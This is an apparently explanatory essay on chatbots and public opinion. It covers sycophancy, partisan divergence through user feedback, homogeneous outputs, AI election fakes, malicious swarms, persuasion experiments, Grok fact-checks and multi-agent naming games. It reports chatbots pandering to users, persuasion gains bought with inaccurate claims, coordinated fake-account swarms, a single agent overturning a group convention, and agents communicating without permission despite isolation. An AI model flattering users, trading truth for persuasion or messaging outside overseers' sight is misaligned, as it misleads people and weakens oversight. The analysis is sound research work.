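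The largest simplification is that the woman learns about vaccines only from the chatbot. Suppose she also hears one unbiased fact from elsewhere for each reply from the chatbot that picks agreeable truths. The evidence then starts to favor the false belief when she is about 92% confident in it, up from about 71%. With two outside facts for each reply, the evidence favors the truth however confident she is in the false belief. Outside facts help only if she believes their sources. If she has learned to distrust her doctor and her newspaper, or has stopped speaking to her family as Torres did, she again relies on the chatbot alone.

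## Whether chatbots draw people together or apart

A chatbot that agrees with people can make them surer of what they already thought, but its effect on a whole country also depends on whether it brings people with different politics closer together or moves them further apart. Writers have made three rival predictions. One is that chatbots will pull everyone toward a center defined by expert opinion. Another is that people with different politics will choose different chatbots, which will become more different as they learn from their users. The third is that people will end up with the same few ideas, whatever their politics.

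| Prediction | Answers from different chatbots | Gap between the parties' views | Variety of ideas within a party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence on experts | Similar, and close to expert opinion | Shrinks | Could rise or fall |
| Fragmentation by audience | Increasingly different, in line with their users' politics | Grows | Could rise or fall |
| Sameness of ideas | Similar, even where no answer is correct | May not change | Shrinks |

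People's views on an issue can't both converge and fragment, but their ideas can be similar in either case. Speechwriters for two parties, for example, could disagree about every policy and still all compare time to a river.

### Why chatbots might favor experts

The philosopher Dan Williams argued for convergence in a March 2026 essay, *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*. He thinks social media shifted influence from experts to ordinary people, and that language models will shift it back. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes his argument that AI companies hope to profit by selling expert-level intelligence to everyone, and that a partisan or misinformed chatbot would be a poor product. He adds that the companies risk lawsuits and bad publicity if their chatbots give dangerous or false answers.

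Williams also thinks chatbots are more polite than experts, who can seem condescending when they try to educate the public. And a chatbot can go through the evidence with one person and respond to her particular doubts, which no newspaper or broadcast can do.

The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* reaches a similar conclusion from the way companies build chatbots. Only a few companies can afford to train a leading model. They hire from the same pool of a few thousand researchers and train on much the same text, in which newspapers and academic publishers are heavily overrepresented. The article argues that chatbots' mistakes lean toward mainstream opinion. When xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, Grok praised Hitler within days, and the company had to undo many of the changes.

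The argument from incentives is weakest on politics. Someone who gets bad advice from a chatbot about her boiler will find out when the boiler stays cold, but if it misleads her about whether immigration lowers wages, she will probably never know, and she may like the answer. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* models an AI adviser whose objective includes both accuracy and how its user feels. It tilts its advice toward what the user would like to believe. A naive user mistakes this tilt for information. Even a savvy user, who can correct for the predictable part of the tilt, learns less, because the adviser's answers also respond less to the facts.

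According to the news site Hvylya, Williams calls his thesis "highly speculative" and says that his own use of language models did the most to convince him.

### Burn-Murdoch's simulated conversations

Later that month, John Burn-Murdoch tried to test the idea in a Financial Times article, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. He used tens of thousands of responses to questions about policy and society, which Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) traces to the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey. He reported that every chatbot he tested nudged people away from the most extreme positions. Grok guided conversations toward the center-right, and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek guided them toward the center-left. This held on average even when the chatbots knew a user's politics. They also almost never agreed with claims that elections were rigged or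 that vaccines cause autism.

No people took part in these conversations. The fullest description of the method comes from a critic, James Rosen-Birch, writing in UnHerd (2026). Burn-Murdoch had language models play the users and discuss political subjects with each chatbot. He then estimated where each user would end up by averaging the user's first opinion with the chatbot's response:

new position = 0.8 × user's first position + 0.2 × chatbot's position

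Suppose two users start at −8 and +8 on a scale from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). The table shows the formula's results for three invented chatbots.

| Chatbot | Its position with each user | Users' new positions | Gap between users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone the same answer | −2 and −2 | −6.8 and +6.0 | 12.8 |
| Leans toward each user | −5 and +1 | −7.4 and +6.6 | 14.0 |
| Agrees completely | −8 and +8 | −8.0 and +8.0 | 16.0 |

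With this formula, two such users can move apart only if the chatbot's positions are further apart than theirs. The simulation is therefore evidence that chatbots take milder positions than hardliners do. It can't show how much real people move, because the 20% weight is an assumption.

Burn-Murdoch based that weight on a study of persuasion published in *Science*. Rosen-Birch objects that the chatbots in the study were instructed to persuade people, and that the study doesn't support a shift of 20% for every user and topic. He also doubts that a language model's response to another language model is good evidence of how a person would respond. Both objections are sound. Rosen-Birch is less fair when he accuses Burn-Murdoch of completely ignoring sycophancy, since Burn-Murdoch says he allowed for it.

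A blog post, From Arse to Elbow's *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), questions what "extreme" meant. After exchanging messages with Burn-Murdoch, the blogger concluded that the survey questions had been chosen to bring out differences between the parties, and that the far-left position was roughly Barack Obama's. If so, some of the people the chatbots "moderated" were ordinary Democrats. The blogger also asks why the simulated public stayed divided into two camps after the nudge. It stayed divided because, under the formula, everyone keeps 80% of their starting position. If the same nudge were repeated ten times and never wore off, only about 11% of the original gap would remain, but nobody knows whether real nudges add up like that.

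Chatbots may also seem moderate only because their views are averaged across topics. *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent* compares 31 models with American legislators, judges and voters. It finds that the models' small overall lean is the net result of extreme views on particular topics that offset one another. A chatbot that is far to the left on one issue and far to the right on another could pull its users away from the middle on both.

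### How a chatbot can pander and still moderate

In *AI Pandering*, chatbots moved toward the user's view in most conversations. This finding and Burn-Murdoch's can both be true of the same chatbot, although they seem to contradict each other. The second chatbot in the table gives the right-wing user an answer three points further right than it would give a neutral person, but still seven points to the left of his own view. Researchers would find pandering if they compared the answers it gives different people, and moderation if they compared its answers with each user's own views.

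A chatbot's effect on a user's views depends on how people respond to partial agreement. Burn-Murdoch's formula assumes that they settle between their own view and the chatbot's. Sunstein's account of group polarization suggests that someone who hears several new arguments for his own side may instead become more extreme, even if the speaker is milder than he is. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, one-sided facts did make people's attitudes more extreme.

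### Experiments with real users

Real people have discussed politics with chatbots in several experiments, but mostly with chatbots that researchers had set up for a purpose. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) describes an experiment with American Democrats and Republicans that began in September 2025. The chatbot defied expectations by either disagreeing with participants while representing their own party or agreeing with them while representing the other. These conversations reduced polarization, which fits the idea that people overestimate how far apart the parties are. However, an ordinary chatbot doesn't pose as a friendly member of the other party.

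*Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) reports that the form of a conversation also matters. Participants argued for or against their own view with an AI partner that opened with a provocative remark. In the debate version the AI kept trying to win, and in the discussion version it looked for common ground. The median conversation lasted about 16 minutes. The two versions affected attitudes toward the other side differently, so talking to a chatbot may not have a single effect.

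The average result can also hide opposite effects on different people. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) points out that a chatbot may open the same way with two participants, but their replies soon lead to different conversations. Random assignment can show the average effect of being given a rude chatbot, for example, but not the effect of any particular exchange. If half the participants calm down and the other half become more stubborn, the experiment may find no average change.

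The closest test of ordinary use is still Rathje and colleagues' study, in which a short conversation with an unmodified GPT-4o didn't significantly change how extreme people's views were. To test convergence properly, researchers would have to give randomly chosen people a chatbot for months and see whether their views moved closer together than those of people without one.

### Different chatbots for different parties

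The case for convergence assumes that the leading chatbots will stay alike. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, describe how they might not. If conservatives prefer one chatbot and liberals another, and each company trains on its own users' ratings, the chatbots could drift apart and attract even more one-sided audiences. The researchers call this the centrifugal alignment spiral. It requires three conditions:

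1. People's politics must affect which chatbot they choose.
2. Feedback from different audiences must cause lasting differences between the chatbots, and not only on the questions that users rated.
3. Users must notice those differences and choose accordingly.

The evidence for the first condition comes from a companion experiment in which 1,884 Americans judged answers from four AI systems and then chose one to use. Republicans were more likely to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties' choices was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 points in a later one that paid participants for accurate answers. This is some evidence against Williams's argument, because people with money at stake still chose along party lines, although they may have sincerely believed they were choosing the more accurate system. Most participants (71%)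 returned to a system they had preferred before.

For the second condition, the team trained pairs of identical language models on feedback from invented users. One model's users were 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other's were 10% Democrats and 90% Republicans. The training used the 500 Pew Research Center survey questions on which the parties disagreed most. Each model wrote eight answers to each question, and each invented user preferred the answer most popular among real members of their party and rejected the least popular one.

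The researchers then asked both models 160 survey questions that had played no part in the training, again chosen for their large partisan gaps. They did this five times with each of three models, and also tried a gentler form of training on two of them:

| Model | Unseen questions on which the pair gave different answers | Same, with gentler training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% | 3.1% |
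| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% | Not tested |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% | 3.8% |

Some of these differences could be random, because the team didn't train any pairs on the same audience for comparison. The direction of the differences is better evidence. In all five runs with each model, the version trained on mostly Democratic feedback gave answers that Democrats favored more. If the direction were random, the chance of this happening for a given model would be 1 in 32.

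The researchers also left whole subjects, such as economic policy, out of the training and then tested the models on them. The Qwen models still gave different answers to more than a third of the questions, and the differences followed party lines. The other two models showed weaker and less consistent effects.

Törnberg and colleagues reasonably call the experiment a stress test, so these numbers aren't estimates of what is happening to commercial chatbots. The experiment used synthetic feedback and a deliberately strong contrast between audiences. Real Democrats disagree with one another, and most of what people ask a chatbot has nothing to do with politics. With gentler training, the models barely diverged.

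### Mixing the feedback

A company could weaken the process by training on a mixture of everyone's feedback. The team tested this on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, by replacing part of each audience with users drawn from the whole survey population:

| Share of feedback from the whole population | Gap between the audiences' shares of Democrats | Questions on which the pair differed |
|---|---|---|
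| 0% | 80 points | 31.9% |
| 25% | 60 points | 21.3% |
| 50% | 40 points | 16.9% |
| 75% | 20 points | 10.0% |
| 100% | 0 points | 3.8% |

The differences between the models shrank roughly in proportion to the difference between their audiences. The remaining 3.8% is a rough estimate of how much two models can differ by chance. But the team ran each version only once, on one small model, so the exact figures could easily change.

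Pooling ratings is hardest, and matters most, when different groups use different companies' chatbots. A company can pool the ratings of all its own users, but if conservatives use Grok and liberals use Claude, the two companies would have to share data or agree on a common reference set, and somebody would have to decide whose preferences that set represents.

### A simulated market for chatbots

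No single experiment could follow the whole process through many rounds, so Törnberg and colleagues simulated it with 5,000 users and four chatbots. Everyone has a political position between −1 and 1. In each of 100 rounds, users tend to choose chatbots close to their own position, and a number α sets how much closeness matters to them. Each chatbot then moves toward its users' average feedback and is also pulled back toward the center:

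next position = position + η × (average feedback − position) − λ × position

η is how strongly the chatbot responds to feedback, and λ is the strength of the pull toward the center. In the standard version, η is 0.05 and λ is 0.01. Suppose one chatbot is at 0.1, slightly to the right, while the average chatbot is at the center. If α is 4, its audience's average is about 0.16, by a rough calculation from these rules. The feedback moves the chatbot 0.003 to the right and the pull moves it 0.001 back, so it ends the round further to the right. If α is 2, its audience's average is about 0.08, and the feedback and the pull both move it toward the center.

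For small differences, the same calculation gives the condition under which chatbots drift apart:

α × (users' average distance from the center) > 1 + λ/η

The simulated users are about 0.41 from the center on average, so the chatbots drift apart if α is above about 2.9. Nobody knows the true value of α. The researchers estimated it from the companion experiment, but their estimates run from about 1 to about 4, depending on how large a difference people perceive between chatbots. The simulation therefore can't predict whether the real market will fragment, and the researchers don't claim that it can.

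The spiral depended on each chatbot learning from the people who chose it. When the researchers shuffled the feedback so that each chatbot learned from random users, the chatbots hardly diverged, even though people still chose among them based on politics. When the spiral did occur, the chatbots mostly kept their starting order, so a small early difference could decide which became the conservative one. A split that arose this way would be emergent, since no company would have assigned its chatbot a political side.

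The third condition is untested because nobody has checked whether people notice and prefer the differences that such feedback creates. A single chatbot might also satisfy everyone by answering each user differently. In an exploratory test, the researchers trained models on feedback labeled with the user's party. One model, Mistral-7B, then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to roughly a fifth of new questions. If a chatbot did this, people would have less reason to switch to another, but they would still get different answers, and anyone else would find the differences harder to notice.

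### The same metaphor from every model

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) studied variety beyond political positions, using requests with many good answers, such as writing a motto or a story. The researchers took 100 such requests from real conversations with chatbots and collected 50 answers to each request from each of more than 70 models. They reported on 25 of the models in detail.

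The team turned each answer into a position in a shared space, much as LinkedIn does with posts, and scored each pair for similarity, with 1 for the closest match and about 0 for unrelated texts. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote the same motto for a page about success and wealth: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

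The best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. The paper reported that answers from 25 models formed two main clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute this in a reply, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They asked 15 newer models the same kind of question and had another language model record what each of the 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. Some answers offered several metaphors. In a set of the original team's data, the river's share was 90.2% and the weaver's was 3.3%. So the answers formed one dominant cluster and many small ones. This corrects the description of the answers but hardly refutes the worry that they are too alike, since one dominant idea is even less varied than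 two.

Their objection to the baseline is more serious. The original paper compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20–32% of them scored above 0.8. A score of 0.71 between two models may therefore mean only that both answered the same question in a similar style. The original pairs still scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas, so some of the effect survived.

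Neither team compared the models with people. If 750 people each wrote a metaphor about time, many would probably choose a river, but nobody knows whether 80% would. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics in the reply. Schaeffer and colleagues got more variety when they changed their prompts to encourage it, so users aren't stuck with the default answers, though most probably accept the first one they get.

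### From models back to people

Similar answers would matter more if people absorbed them and later models learned from what those people wrote. Qiu and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop could entrench existing ideas. A similar loop made people's choices more alike in Chaney and colleagues' simulated recommenders.

The researchers used WildChat to look for the loop outside a simulation. WildChat is a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT through a third-party site, covering about a year and several versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers measured the variety of concepts in the users' own messages and treated a loss of variety as an early sign of lock-in.

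This measure has the advantage of describing people instead of models. But a loss of variety is a much weaker condition than lock-in, as the researchers acknowledge, because people who write about fewer things may still change their minds about them. Variety could also fall for other reasons. For example, if a new version of the model is better at programming, more programmers may visit the site, and users' messages will become more alike without anyone's ideas narrowing. The analysis also assumes that people use this site in much the same way as others use ChatGPT.

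### When everyone makes the same mistake

These studies don't measure whether chatbots make the same errors, because a metaphor can't be wrong. But if models share training text, methods and staff, they probably share some errors too. Shared errors change the risk to a society even if each answer is as reliable as before.

Suppose 1,000 towns must each decide whether a new water treatment is safe, and whatever advice a town uses has a 10% chance of being wrong.

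| Source of advice | Average number of towns that get it wrong | Chance that at least half get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A separate adviser for each town | 100 | Practically zero |
| Four independent chatbots, each used by 250 towns | 100 | About 5% |
| One chatbot for all | 100 | 10% |

The average is the same in every row, so a test of accuracy would find no difference between them. Errors don't have to be identical to be dangerous, either. If n towns each have a probability p of being wrong, and the correlation between any two towns' errors is ρ, then:

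variance of the share of towns that are wrong = p(1 − p) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With separate advisers, ρ is 0, and the number of towns that get it wrong typically varies by about 9 around the average of 100. With a correlation of only 0.1, it varies by about 95. Adding more towns doesn't help, because a larger n shrinks only the last term in the formula.

Convergence on expert opinion could therefore make people both better informed and more vulnerable. If a shared chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, the average number of mistaken towns falls from 100 to 50, but all 1,000 towns are wrong together on one question in 20. Williams himself warns that experts are sometimes wrong and that losing variety of opinion could be dangerous. A town that makes a mistake alone can also learn from its neighbors' different results, which it can't do if every town has followed the same advice.

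## Language models that post, persuade and act in groups

In the example of the 1,000 towns, each town consulted a chatbot in private. Language models also write for other people, in campaign ads, news stories and replies on X, and some now write mostly to one another. They can produce more misinformation or make it more convincing, and they can reduce it by checking claims for people who ask.

### Fakes in the 2024 and 2026 elections

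About 3.7 billion people in 72 countries were eligible to vote in 2024. Many people feared that AI-written misinformation and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) would overwhelm these elections, as Schneier and Sanders (2024) recall in *The apocalypse that wasn't*. The Abundance Institute's *Part V*, a review of that year's American election, lists Harris and Raskin's talk among the early warnings. The review found no evidence that generative AI had harmed the election's process or outcome.

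The best-known American fake of 2024 was a phone call that used a clone of Joe Biden's voice. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* (2024), a New Orleans street magician made the audio in 20 minutes for $1, and the political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. The call stood out partly because nobody did it again. AI did not drive two of the biggest false stories of that autumn, about pet-eating and federal hurricane relief. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* argues that politicians' willingness to lie mattered much more than AI, and that persuading masses of people is hard with any tool. The cascade model suggests another reason AI mattered less, which is that easily generated text adds false posts without making anyone more willing to pass them on.

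AI was far more common in the American midterms of 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political ads, found less than $50,000 spent on AI-made ads in the whole 2024 cycle. By October 11, 2026, it had counted 220 such ads costing $137 million, according to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026). Only 27% of them carried an AI disclaimer. After the election, the project estimated the total cost of AI-made ads at $187 million or more.

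Even so, the feared deception did not appear. *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* (Kotran, 2026) quotes a field report by Harvard's Ash Center, which by late October had found no standout case of deepfakes significantly misleading a particular group of voters. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) reached a similar conclusion after the vote, though this was a judgment rather than a measurement.

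KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) bases the claim in its title on the opinions of political strategists. A lack of scandals doesn't prove that the ads had no effect. More than 90% of the spending supported Republicans, many of whom lost, but they might have lost by more without the ads. To measure the effect, researchers would have to show the ads to randomly chosen voters and compare those voters with others who hadn't seen the ads.

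The spending total also combines very different ads. One showed the Michigan Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed in a Trojan horse with other left-wing politicians in Greek armor, which was obviously not real footage. Another showed him laughing at cards that read "Death to America," and could have misled viewers who missed its disclaimer. Neither ad is an emergent effect, because someone ordered each one and anyone can find what is wrong with it by examining that ad alone.

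Some fakes are harder to notice. In October, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were using ChatGPT to write news stories under the names of seven imaginary reporters. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the operatives tried to place almost 100 stories with small and medium-size outlets around the world, and that legitimate outlets published some of their work.

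Other fakes are aimed at chatbots. Hindustan Times' *AI is disrupting the art of campaigning* reports that a cybersecurity firm found dozens of websites, apparently AI-generated, that posed as local newspapers to trick chatbots into giving favorable coverage. Researchers who measure exposure by counting visits to dubious websites could miss the effect of such sites, because a chatbot could repeat a story to many people even if almost nobody visits the site it came from.

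### Invented crowds

A larger worry is that AI could fake a whole community. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2025), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, coordinate toward shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Older networks of fake accounts often gave themselves away by posting the same things at the same times. A swarm could avoid this by giving each account its own slang, interests and schedule.

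Such a swarm could persuade people by making an opinion look popular. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20% chance that officials miscounted an election. Five strangers then tell her that they saw problems at their polling places, and she considers each report 1.5 times as likely if there was a miscount as if there wasn't. If she believes that they are five people reporting independently, she should multiply her odds by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, which raises her confidence to about 65%. But if one operator controls all five accounts, they should count as at most one report, which would raise her confidence only to 27%.

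Schroeder and colleagues describe these as harms that swarms could cause, without claiming that they already have. They point out that Russia's 2016 Twitter operation, which people ran by hand, had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They think AI could overcome the limits that cost and speed placed on that operation, and could also help an operator find and infiltrate receptive communities. But even a thousand fluent accounts would need an audience, and the easiest people to attract may be those who already agree with them.

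The researchers want platforms to defend against swarms by looking for statistically unusual coordination instead of judging whether each post is true. They expect attackers to respond by imitating real grassroots movements, so they aim to make swarms more expensive to run and easier to catch rather than to stop them entirely.

A false consensus of this kind isn't emergent, because the operator wants it, but a general loss of trust could be. If people learn that many accounts are fake, they may start to doubt real strangers too, or retreat into private groups. This loss of trust would pass all three tests if the operators had only wanted to win an election. But Schroeder and colleagues warn that some operators might welcome being exposed because it spreads distrust.

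### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Conversation may persuade people more than ads or posts do. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues, in experiments with 76,977 participants, for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and different instructions up to 27%. Tailoring messages to the individual or using a larger model mattered less.

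The most effective methods worked by getting models to use more information. But when the team checked 466,769 claims, they found that where these methods increased persuasion, they also systematically reduced accuracy. One possible reason is that the models run out of good evidence. If a policy has six solid facts in its favor and a model has learned that twenty claims persuade better than six, the other fourteen may be inaccurate.

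This matters when campaigns compete. Suppose two parties each train a chatbot to be as persuasive as possible. Their effects on the vote might cancel out, while voters on both sides hear more false claims. Neither party would have intended this, and someone reading a single conversation might notice a false claim but not the increase across the electorate. That increase would be an emergent effect of the competition, though nobody has observed it yet.

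### Chatbots against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a later study, compared the persuasiveness of AI and skilled people. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics.

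The human persuaders included random members of the public, the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The best persuaders could win up to £1,000. Later, 43 of the debaters returned after coaching in which they practiced against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

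| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among participants who had opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

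The AI's main advantage seems to have been speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. So the AI may have done better only because it fit more argument into the same conversation, an advantage a campaign could still use.

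In real campaigns, the main difficulty is getting people to talk. Participants in the experiment had agreed to a conversation, but voters can ignore a text message. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a partner at the Democratic firm Vector Political says the firm sent over 3 million texts in the 2026 cycle, leading to over 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2 for every 100 texts. If each text went to a different person and every conversation moved opinion by 13 points, roughly the AI's effect in the experiment when measured right after the conversation, the average shift among everyone who got a text would be about 0.15 points.

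A shift that small could still decide a very close election. The shift could also grow if people started discussing politics with the chatbots they already use. So far, few do so on purpose. In the Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026), a survey of 5,273 adults in October, 8% said they were using chatbots for information about the elections. Of that group, 40%, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to vote.

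But people can get AI answers without opening a chatbot. At least 38% of voters had received election information from an AI summary in a search engine, according to a trade body of political consultants cited in the Hindustan Times article.

### Asking a chatbot whether something is true

Chatbots can supply many facts quickly, which should also help them correct false beliefs. The 2026 paper by Hackenburg and colleagues cites research in which AI persuaded people to reject conspiracy theories and research in which it persuaded people to adopt them. Whether such conversations reduce misinformation therefore depends on the chatbot's goal and whether its facts are right.

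Many people now ask for corrections themselves. In Pew's survey, 71% of those using chatbots for election information wanted to check something they had heard or read. On X, a user who doubts a post can tag Grok and ask whether it is true, and Grok typically answers in public within seconds. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a count of 1,555,275 English-language requests to Grok and Perplexity, another AI assistant, between February and September 2025. Some users tag the bot to mock whoever wrote the post, not out of sincere doubt.

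The same research compared Grok with three professional fact-checkers on 188 posts. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%). This is a modest standard, because the fact-checkers often disagreed and agreement does not guarantee accuracy.

A correct answer also has to reach the people who see the false post. *Fact-check?* reports that Grok's answers often had small audiences, based on an analysis of 169,137 exchanges. Suppose each share of a false post leads to 0.9 more on average, for an expected total of 10 posts. If one viewer in twenty sees Grok's correction and becomes half as likely to reshare, the expected total falls only to about 8. If every viewer saw it, the total would fall below 2.

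A community note appears on the post itself, so it can reach many more viewers, but few posts get one. *Asking Grok* (2026) examined 69,157 posts that users had asked Grok about and found that only 4.9% had received a note, counting notes that X never displayed. For most of these posts, Grok's reply may have been the only check available on X.

Ahmed describes tests that the Brennan Center, a policy institute, ran between February and August 2026. Popular chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even if they had made the material themselves. A chatbot can compare a familiar claim about voting machines with a large written record, which doesn't yet exist for a new fake video.

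### How a group of models agrees on a name

Language models can also influence one another. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, published in *Science Advances* in 2025, studied this with the naming game, which researchers had earlier used to explain how people come to share words without anyone choosing them. The standard version had 24 agents, all running the same language model:

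1. A program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent chooses a letter from a list of ten without knowing what the other will choose. The list is in a new random order every time.
3. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. The program adds the result to each agent's memory, which holds its last five turns, and picks another pair.

The instructions don't mention a group, so an agent has a reason to match only its current partner. Even so, every group eventually settled on a single letter. With three of the four models tested, this happened by the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

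The agents almost always kept their letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. A letter that gets slightly ahead therefore produces more matches, so more agents keep it. This is much like the Pólya urn, in which early clicks made one of two identical videos popular, except that here the leading letter takes over completely.

### A preference that appears by the third turn

Across many games, some letters won much more often than others, whereas luck alone would have made each win about equally often. When the list was the whole alphabet, the group always chose "A". Individual agents strongly preferred "A" from the start, so this was not an emergent effect.

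The surprising results came from games with only two letters, Q and M. Agents with empty memories showed no statistically significant preference in any of the four models, but the groups still favored one letter. The researchers traced the preference in Meta's Llama 3.1 by checking what an agent did after different experiences:

| What the agent remembers | Chance that it picks M next |
|---|---|
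| Nothing | 50.8% |
| One match on Q | 0.3% |
| One match on M | 99.0% |
| One mismatch after picking Q | 95.1% |
| One mismatch after picking M | 0.5% |
| Mismatches after picking Q, then M | 54.9% |
| Mismatches after picking M, then Q | 84.8% |

The last two rows should mirror each other if the agent treats the letters alike. But an agent that has failed with M and then with Q returns to M 84.8% of the time, while one that has failed with Q and then with M returns to Q only 45.1% of the time. Averaged over the eight most likely memories, the chance of picking M on the third turn is 56.3%. More agents then find partners who say M, and M's small advantage grows until everyone uses it.

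The group's preference passes the tests for an emergent effect. It is a property of the population, agents earned the same points for any match, and nobody could detect it from one agent's choice. But the claim that individual agents are unbiased needs a qualification. They showed no clear bias on their first turn, yet the table shows that a single agent's reactions to its memories are biased. A developer could find this bias by giving one agent many different histories. Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers should test groups of models as well as single ones. Testing single models with realistic histories would be a useful intermediate step.

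The researchers also tested how easily a few agents could overturn an established convention by always insisting on the other letter. In earlier experiments with people, this took about 25% of the group. Among the models, it took from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. The 2% came from a group of 48, so one agent was enough. With Llama 3.1, groups using the weaker letter switched to the stronger one without any pressure.

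If one stubborn agent can change a whole group, an attacker might need to control only one agent to influence a system of many. But these agents had short memories, met at random, all ran the same model and had no reason to prefer one letter over another. Agents with a reason to prefer one option, or with access to outside facts, might be harder to sway.

### A social network for agents

Agents also communicate outside such games, sometimes without permission. In August 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported unplanned communication among about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another.

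Moltbook is a website like Reddit where AI agents post, comment and vote. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) calls it the largest public society of agents to date, with over two million registered, and says that no humans take part in the interactions.

That last claim is doubtful. *Form Without Function* (2026), another study of Moltbook, cites a report by the security company Wiz about an exposed database containing millions of API keys, the credentials that programs use to access a service. The report's title describes Moltbook as a social network that "any human can control." Even without a security flaw, someone who sets up an agent can tell it what to post. It remains unclear how much of the activity people directed, and the number of registered agents isn't enough to tell.

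The posts may also be less social than they look. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) points out that a network can have short paths between its members, as human networks do, even if none of them hold a real conversation. It suggests that Moltbook may be largely a shallow imitation of human posting, or that any social behavior among agents may be very different from human friendship and discussion.

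*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that the top 10% of agents on Moltbook received nearly half of all incoming interactions. Attention was also unequal on Larooij and Törnberg's simulated platform.

If the agents produced this inequality on their own, it is probably emergent. It is a property of the whole network and can't be seen in any single post. If people told popular agents what to write, or used many agents to promote one another, some of it was deliberate. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from a record of who replied to whom, because a post that a person dictated looks the same as one that an agent wrote unprompted. They would need to see the instructions people gave their agents.
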